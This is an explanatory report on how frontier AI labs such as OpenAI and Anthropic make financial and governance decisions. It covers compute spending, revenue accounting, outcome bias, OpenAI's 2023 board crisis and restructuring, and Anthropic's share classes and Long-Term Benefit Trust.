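# How frontier AI labs make strategic and product decisions, and how outsiders judge them

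## What AI labs decide and what outsiders can see

Frontier AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and the rocket company SpaceX now owns under the name SpaceXAI. They all need enormous amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab just under a million and SpaceXAI 615,000.

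The labs differ more in their ownership than in their products. A nonprofit parent appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI are divisions of listed companies, which can fund them from other businesses.

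Every lab makes the same few kinds of decision, whoever owns it. The most important is who controls the lab, because whoever can appoint and dismiss the directors can reverse all the others. A lab also chooses what to work on, such as a chatbot for a billion consumers, a coding tool for engineers, or research with no product planned. It can charge a subscription, charge for each token (a fragment of text, the unit in which labs meter use), or charge nothing and sell advertising. It chooses how reliable to make its service, since spare capacity and careful software updates both cost money. It decides when a model is safe enough to release, and to whom. It also decides how much compute to buy, usually years before it knows how many customers it will have.

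### Where the money goes

OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which leaked in June 2026, give an unusually full picture of one lab's spending. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, put revenue at $13.07 billion and total costs at $34 billion. According to the technology site TechSpot, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, and more than half of that went to Microsoft, one of the companies that rent it data centres. The direct cost of providing the service was another $7.5 billion. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, put sales and marketing at $5.73 billion.

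Training builds a model, and inference runs it to answer users. Much of the same hardware can do either job, so a chip used for training can't bring in immediate revenue from inference at the same time. Training earns nothing until a new model ships, and perhaps not much then, but a lab that stops training will soon have an inferior product to sell. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and training, counting research with training, after leaning more towards research the year before.

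Staff cost a lab money through their pay and the experiments they run. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs at $4.1 billion for research and training compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. It based the estimates on press reports and called the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative.

The split is hard because a lab fixes much of its compute bill before it knows its sales. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that about 70% of the company's large infrastructure contracts, by value, are non-cancellable. The figure comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Many of Anthropic's customers, however, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026)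 describes this mismatch as a threat to the company if business conditions change. Buying too little compute also hurts. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter of 2026, which Anthropic blamed mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices.

### Revenue, margin and profit

Labs often announce run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst converted a $65 billion run-rate back into monthly sales of about $5.4 billion. Recorded revenue is what the accounts show for a period that has ended. Anthropic had a run-rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025, but Sacra puts its recorded revenue for that year at $4.585 billion. The two figures can both be accurate because sales were growing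 so fast that the pace at the end of the year was about twice the year's average.

An invented customer shows how the other terms work. She starts in October and pays $100 a month through a cloud company, which resells the lab's model and keeps $20. Running the model for her costs the lab $40 a month. Under gross reporting the lab counts all $100 as revenue; under net reporting it counts only the $80 it keeps. By December, gross reporting gives a run-rate of $1,200 from this customer and recorded revenue of $300 for the year. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, also moves with the method:

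| How the lab reports one month | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | $80 | $40 | 50% |
| Gross, with the reseller's cut as a direct cost | $100 | $60 | 40% |
| Gross, with the reseller's cut as a marketing expense | $100 | $40 | 60% |

The lab ends the month with $40 in every case. Accountants choose between gross and net based on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. If the lab controls it, the lab is the "principal" and reports gross. If the cloud company does, the lab has in effect sold the service to the cloud company for $80.

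Real resale arrangements are more complicated than this one. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models and also sell it compute. The research firm Futurum Group argued in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic's reporting method inflated its headline revenue relative to rivals that report net.

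The leaked figures of $13.07 billion in revenue and $7.5 billion in direct costs imply that OpenAI's gross margin was about 43% in 2025. A company with a healthy gross margin can still make a huge loss, because gross margin leaves out research and training costs. Anthropic publishes a ratio of revenue to compute spending, which was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This ratio can be mistaken for a margin, but it counts compute for research as well as for customers and leaves out other costs.

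Whether Anthropic made money in the first half of 2026 depends on the measure used. Tully reported a loss of $80 billion, an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, and free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of about $3.45 billion. Most of the loss came from notes that investors could convert into shares. As the company's valuation rose, those notes became a larger liability on paper, but the company paid out no cash. The adjusted profit is also an imperfect measure because it excludes pay in shares, which reduces existing shareholders' ownership stakes even when it uses no cash.

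### Who judges the labs, and on what evidence

Investors often see the most, and see it early. In summer 2025, OpenAI showed them documents that projected about $22 billion of spending for the year against $13 billion of sales. Fortune (2025) reported on the documents in November. The sales forecast was nearly exact. The accounts later showed costs of $34 billion, though this total may not cover the same items as the projected spending. Investors who already hold shares also gain when other people think well of the company, which is a reason to discount their public praise.

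Research firms mostly infer what they can from partial evidence. Epoch AI combines disclosures about electrical power with financial filings, other analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres, but wide uncertainty remains. Its 90% range for Google DeepMind's compute runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* also tracks chip shipments and the labs' job adverts. PitchBook, which covers private companies for investors, used data on compute to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for Anthropic before it had any accounts to check. A firm that sells research has an incentive to offer a precise number when its clients want one, even if the evidence supports only a range.

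Journalists get leaks and interviews, but their sources choose what to leak, and journalists gain more from publishing an exclusive than from waiting to check it. Garfinkle acknowledged the problem and preferred to reserve judgement on OpenAI's leaked figures until the company filed official ones. A prospectus is better evidence because the company can be held liable for serious misstatements in it, but the regulator does not vouch for its accuracy.

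Legal scholars read charters, statutes and court records to work out who has the power to dismiss whom, but these don't show whether anyone would use that power. Some also advise companies or litigants. Safety evaluators test the models themselves and compare a lab's conduct with its safety framework (its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them). They often depend on the lab for early access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. But their funding may depend on public concern about AI, which would give them a reason to emphasize the risks.

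Some forecasters bet on the events they assign probabilities to, and these traders may care only about the exact wording of a question. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (AllMind, 2026) reported that on 6 September 2026 the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of Anthropic listing its shares by the end of October at 88.5%. Anthropic listed in November. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported a first-day close of just over $97. Buyers could call that a success, while a seller might call it proof that the company had priced its shares too low.

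### Judging a decision by its result

One miss is weak evidence that the 88.5% forecast was bad, because events with that probability fail to happen about one time in nine. One result is similarly weak evidence about the quality of a decision, but commentators on AI labs sometimes overlook this. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* credited Anthropic with spending discipline and reported that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had weakened demand for its shares. The same article reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, from a newsletter by taekim, reached the opposite verdict. It said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, increasingly looked right and that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating how fast demand for compute would grow. Both judged OpenAI's spending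 by results that came after the decision to spend, Axios by the market for OpenAI's shares and the newsletter by the growth in demand for compute.

Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that tested for it. Participants were given all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the odds, so knowing the result should not have changed a fair assessment.

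In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the result ought to count. Seven said no, but their own ratings still favored decisions with good results.

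Perhaps a result simply draws attention to the arguments it supports. A second experiment, with 41 students, found some support for this explanation in judgments of physicians' decisions to operate, but none for patients' decisions or for choices about diagnostic tests. The third experiment used money instead of medicine, so that nobody could suspect the decision maker of having hidden knowledge. Forty students judged, among other cases, a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, they rated taking the gamble 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost. They also rated someone who took the safer option about five points lower, on average, if the rejected gamble would have paid off.

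In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the physician had not performed the operation and knew no more than the students did. They excluded ratings from anyone who thought results should count. The remaining ratings still showed a smaller bias, about three points on the 60-point scale, which also appeared in predictions of the physician's future competence.

The fifth most strongly challenges trust in a winning record. Each of 111 students in a class on decision making imagined a partner who chose a deck of cards for both of them, and each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the partner tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, and makes less sense after a red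 card. Among the 29 students whose partner won both times, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them and one became less willing. Among the 29 whose partner lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing, although the losing partner had made the better choice.

These experiments asked small groups of students to judge invented cases. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with a much larger sample of 692 people online, under a plan registered in advance, and again found that a decision's outcome swayed how people rated it.

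Results are still evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that it can be fair to think less of a decision after a bad result when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide it. People can also learn the true odds from a series of similar decisions. Outsiders usually do not know everything an AI lab knew when it made a decision. A single failed product or missed forecast is therefore weak evidence that the lab decides badly, and the same fault three times is much stronger evidence.

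### Questions to ask of each decision

A fair judgement of a lab's decision starts with what the people in charge knew at the time. The best evidence is a document dated before the result, because memory is unreliable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. A fair judgement also considers what else the lab could have done. A compute contract may look less reckless when compared with the cost of the alternative, which could be turning customers away or paying more to rent chips at short notice.

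Outsiders judging a lab's decision can ask who was able to object and whether an objection would have made any difference. A director can vote against a decision, while an employee with misgivings may only be able to raise them, and neither can object effectively without the relevant facts. Outsiders can check this even when the decision turned out well, though people seldom do.

Finally, outsiders can judge a lab by how fast it finds and corrects its errors. What happens after a decision is fair evidence here, because noticing and repairing a mistake depends much less on luck than avoiding one does. But speed also depends on how visible the error is. Customers notice a bad price change within hours and complain, so a quick reversal may reflect their complaints more than the lab's own ability to catch mistakes. A weak safety rule can go unnoticed for a year because nobody outside the lab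 sees it fail.

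## OpenAI's board crisis and change of ownership

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The four had acted within their legal powers, and no investor could outvote them. OpenAI was a lab under a mission guardian, a person or body that investors don't choose and that can override them for the sake of the company's stated mission. Legal scholars still disagree about why the guardians lost. The ownership structure OpenAI adopted in 2025 keeps most of the guardians' powers.

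### A nonprofit that needed investors

Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". As a nonprofit, it had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Musk contributed $38 million in the early years, competed with Altman to run the organisation, and left the board in 2018. According to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman testified that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and that Musk had replied that it might pass to his children.

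Donations did not cover the cost of the research. In 2019 the nonprofit's directors moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could sell shares, but kept full control of it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later increased its commitment to $13 billion. The subsidiary capped investors' profits and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit, but the cap was so high that investors might never have reached it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, put it at up to 100 times the original investment, which would have allowed Microsoft to make $1.3 trillion before the cap applied.

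Every investor received a notice warning that the company's duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The notice, quoted by Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

### Five days in November

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman (its chair) and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. At noon on the Friday, Altman joined a video call with all the other board members except Brockman and learned that he had lost his job and his board seat. In its public announcement, the board accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications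 with the board" but gave no example. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, heard the news moments before the public did.

Fried and Reiter use press reports to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's senior managers and investors led by Thrive Capital pushed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated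 Altman.

Murati signed the letter, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman three days earlier and who later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction. On Wednesday 22 November the board gave in. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

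Press reports at the time attributed the dismissal partly to concerns about safety. They described directors who thought Altman was releasing products too hastily, and a quarrel between him and Toner over her paper, which criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. In sworn accounts that came out at a trial in May 2026, the directors put more emphasis on honesty. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight. In a deposition reported by Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, McCauley said the directors doubted that they could trust what he told them. She also described repeated crises and a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy.

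Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the affair, so they have reason to defend their actions. A memo Sutskever wrote to the board in 2023 is better evidence because it predates the outcome. He confirmed in court that he had accused Altman in the memo of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. The directors therefore had a written complaint from the company's most senior scientist when they acted, though this does not prove that the complaint was accurate.

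### The conversion of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, remove the cap on profits and reduce the nonprofit to a large shareholder without control. The investment group SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. But OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It completed the conversion on 28 October 2025 on terms the attorneys general had set.

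The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. At the conversion they divided ownership and power as follows:

| Holder | Share of the business | Power over its board | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value reaches a set level | Appoints every director and can remove any of them | Veto over changes to the mission, some major transactions, and decisions on safety and security |
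| Microsoft | 27% | Can vote with other shareholders to remove some directors | |
| Staff and other investors | 47% | Same as Microsoft | |

Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period, but only with two-thirds of their votes. If votes follow shareholdings, Microsoft has more than a third of those votes, so the others can't remove a director without its support. The Foundation can also immediately fill any vacated seat with someone it chooses. Fried and Reiter conclude that the removal power has "little bite".

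The attorneys general also changed what the directors may consider. On safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they balance the mission, shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. They have wide discretion in this, and under Delaware law their decision stands if they were informed, had no personal interest in the matter, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve.

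A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand safeguards and halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general required that the committee's chair not sit on the board of the business, and that most of that board's directors be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement.

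On paper this veto is strong, and in one respect stronger than the power the directors had in 2023, because using it doesn't require dismissing anyone. Its weakness is that the Foundation and the business have nearly the same board. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also became directors of the business, so every Foundation director on the committee except the chair also helps run the company it oversees. The public also doesn't know the committee's full powers. The attorneys general can step in if the Foundation neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, the means or the political strength to do it well.

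OpenAI has shortened its mission statement, dropping the phrase about financial return in the 2019 version and the word "safe" in the 2025 version. In an interview for Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Fried said that the second deletion mattered little because the terms set by the attorneys general require the Foundation to attend to safety.

### Musk's lawsuit

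Musk sued in August 2024, when he already owned a rival lab, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted Altman removed from the board, the for-profit conversion undone, and damages for OpenAI's charitable arm. Schrager reported in the Daily Journal that an expert witness for Musk traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

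On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported a three-year time limit, so Musk's suit, filed in August 2024, would ordinarily cover only events since August 2021. OpenAI had argued that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. The jury was advisory, but AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims. She noted that timing was a question of fact, which makes an appeal harder. Musk told reporters that he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

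The verdict removed a threat to the conversion, but jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. They also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire OpenAI's staff counted against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

The court did hear an argument about whether the nonprofit got a fair price. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired by Musk's side, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value to Microsoft and others in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it received in return. A lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that a board doing its job could have obtained more. Both may be right, since the nonprofit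 could have enough money for its mission and still have accepted too little.

### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to give in gradually to investors, founders and staff, who all want profit, because the guardians have no financial reason to resist. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but warn that guardians can also do too much. "Benefit humanity" is too open-ended a goal for any contract to reward guardians for achieving it, and if they also choose their own successors, nobody can dismiss them for misreading it. They may then take a drastic step that hurts both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

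The precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an 11-seat board on which nine directors chose their own colleagues and successors. Unilever ran the finances and operations, while the board was responsible for the brand's integrity and social mission. Unilever and the board kept their disagreements private for two decades. In July 2021, the board, which objected to sales in the occupied territories, had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel.

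Several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, including New York's, worth $111 million. Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6%, which took almost $10 billion off a company worth about $150 billion. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit from the Israeli licensee by permanently giving him the rights to the business in Israel and the territories. The directors had tried to end those sales and, as a result, lost control over them. They sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, and the new parent company imposed term limits that removed three of the directors, after which the rest resigned.

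The evidence about the mission is stronger than the evidence about the financial losses. Unilever published disappointing results at about the time of the boycott announcement, and one of the news reports that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in its shares blames commodity prices in its headline. Gioino gives a larger loss, $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but over a longer period there are more other possible causes. She puts the states' sales at almost $1 billion in total, less than 1% of what Unilever was worth. The directors' defeat was almost complete, but a settlement obliged Unilever to give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups, and an amendment added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. The two sides were soon fighting over the payments. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration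 linked to one of the disputes it covers.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the social mission Unilever had agreed to protect, which concerned such things as sustainable farming and philanthropy. If so, Ben & Jerry's directors replaced their mission with a new one, which is a danger of letting directors choose their own successors. But it isn't obvious that this happened at OpenAI, where the directors were trying to enforce the mission they had inherited.

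### Does OpenAI fit the pattern?

OpenAI's board put investors at grave risk in November 2023 but caused them little lasting loss. Some investors were considering writing their shares down to zero. Three months later, Thrive Capital bought employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. By the time of the trial, the valuation was $852 billion.

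The harm to the mission is harder to judge. Altman stayed, most of the directors who had removed him left the board, and Sutskever and Murati later left OpenAI to found competing companies. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left after learning in late 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team, which prepared for the risks of more advanced AI. Fried and Reiter say OpenAI "may well" have become less safe, and they are right to be uncertain. Sutskever wanted Altman gone before the crisis, so he might have left even if the board had done nothing. OpenAI might also have dissolved Campbell's team under the old directors because of commercial pressure.

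Fried told Gioino that he was not accusing the directors of doing the wrong thing, only describing how it looked "in retrospect". The same caution applies to judging the directors' powers, because one bad result is no better evidence against those powers than against the decision.

There are also very few cases. Fried and Reiter found three companies whose guardians can override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They reasonably exclude Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, because the charitable bodies that control those companies depend on their profits, and Patagonia and Mozilla, because they have no outside investors. But Anthropic has had no such crisis and lets a supermajority of shareholders end its trust, so the warning about guardians whom investors can't remove rests on only OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, which ran for 21 years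 before its crisis. If one such arrangement in four eventually leads to a crisis, two chosen at random would both do so one time in 16, which is unlikely but not very surprising.

Another explanation for the 2023 crisis is that the board used its powers badly. It gave staff no example of what Altman had done, although it had Sutskever's memo. It had no successor who would stand by the decision. Murati lasted two days as interim chief executive and then signed the letter against the board. The board also left Microsoft free to offer every employee a job. None of these failures follows from a nonprofit's right to dismiss a chief executive, since a board elected by investors could have made them all.

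Fried and Reiter would answer that it probably wouldn't have, and they doubt that "normal directors" would have caused either crisis. Their argument has some merit. Directors who answer to investors have to know what investors will tolerate, and would probably have sounded out Microsoft before acting. The board's insulation from investors may have made it both bolder and less informed.

### Amoral drift

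*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* examines the same five days and finds that the guardians were too weak. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" for the way publicly traded companies shed their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy such a company and raise its profits by, say, polluting more. Each small shareholder accepts the money because one vote won't decide the outcome, even if most of them would prefer a clean company. Managers expect this and abandon the commitments before a bidder appears.

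OpenAI had no scattered shareholders of that kind, and its investors had no vote. The pressure came from what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", who have a stake in the profits and also supply something the company can't do without. OpenAI had built defences against shareholders but then gave shares to those who could harm it most. Its engineers held shares that could make them rich, and rival labs would have hired them immediately. Microsoft held 49% and provided the compute. Altman had told an interviewer, for an article published in June 2023, that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

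This explains the board's defeat better than its legal position does. It also suggests that a fuller explanation might not have saved the directors. Outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares, so each employee had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, regardless of what the memo said. Money may not have been the only motive, since some of the 700 signatories presumably liked Altman or feared for the company's work. The chapter describes its account of the board's thinking as speculation, including its suggestion that directors without ties to shareholders could not anticipate how staff and Microsoft would react.

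The chapter's remedies would be hard to put into practice. A lab could tie the number of shares that staff receive to its safety record, but someone would have to measure safety, and such awards usually pay out after three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. It could instead pay staff in cash and raise the money through bonds that convert into shares if the company abandons its mission, but too few investors would buy them to fund a frontier lab. The chapter concludes that if the public believes AI is seriously dangerous, it should not leave the problem to private companies.

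### Was the board wrong to act?

The decision to dismiss Altman is easier to defend than the way the directors carried it out. Their legal duty was to the mission, investors had agreed in writing to come second, and senior colleagues had told them that Altman was misleading people. A board that relies on its chief executive's reports to oversee a company can't do its job if it doesn't believe him. Toner said in 2023 that the directors had aimed to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission.

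Schizer gave the most direct defence of the board in court. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said no board could accept that conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But his opinion relied on facts that Musk's side had supplied and had not proved, and he was paid between $300,000 and $375,000.

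The directors' main error was misjudging how staff and Microsoft would react, which they could have anticipated. They knew that staff held valuable shares and that OpenAI ran on Microsoft's servers. They could have told Microsoft in confidence beforehand, secured a successor's firm commitment, or published the substance of the complaints on the first day. They kept the plan secret because any warning would have given Altman time to rally his supporters, but he still rallied them over a weekend.

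A repeat looks unlikely for now, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. OpenAI has new directors, and it presumably chose people who would behave differently. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board, but that can't be entirely right, because D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and is still on it. Rival labs have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would protect the public less than it might have in 2023, and engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. The Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's profits. All of this makes drift the more immediate danger, even by the account of Fried and Reiter, who warn most strongly about guardians who do too much. In the longer term, they worry about successors whom nobody can foresee, just as nobody at Unilever in 2000 foresaw a fight over Israel.

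The terms themselves may not last that long. Fried told Gioino that if investors object to OpenAI's structure when it tries to list its shares, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the terms.

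## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock market listing

Anthropic reached the stock market before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Public shareholders can't outvote the company's seven founders, and they have no say over most of its directors. Those directors are chosen by the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic published its plans for the trust in 2023, but the founders' extra votes are more recent. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had such votes before, and that the aim was to protect them from outside shareholders.

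### Five classes of share

The rules come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October. They separate ownership from control by dividing the company's stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One vote per share on general matters, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
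| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The founders' company (a single share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of any director the trust doesn't choose. The trust's majority and the founders' majority can't be added together because, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, they are not percentages of the same vote. The trustees fill four of the seven board seats without consulting shareholders, and the founders normally decide who fills the other three.

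The founders hold the Class F share through the Founder LLC. Its members are Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president and chair of the board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and would ordinarily lose most of their votes by doing so. But a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how the Class F share votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

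That share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founders can lose their place by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or giving cause for removal. But *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters article reposted by Ya Libnan, described the test as counting "co-founders or their successors", so the share could outlast the founders.

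Extra votes for founders are no longer unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control helps a company, because the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it.

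### The trustees and their majority

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. Anthropic has said it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four is known mainly for work on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

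Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's did. There may be other rules about who can serve. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the company's charter shortly before the listing and noted that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

Under that charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. Notice gives the trustees time to respond but no veto. Popular AI reports that the prospectus explicitly states that they have no authority over daily management and strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. Formally, it can do so only through the board,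 by persuading the directors or replacing them. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, has a committee that can halt a release directly.

The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement of the majority. It ended in May, when Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned. The Chinese news site Ifeng, summarising a TechCrunch article, reported that the board still had a vacancy in late October.

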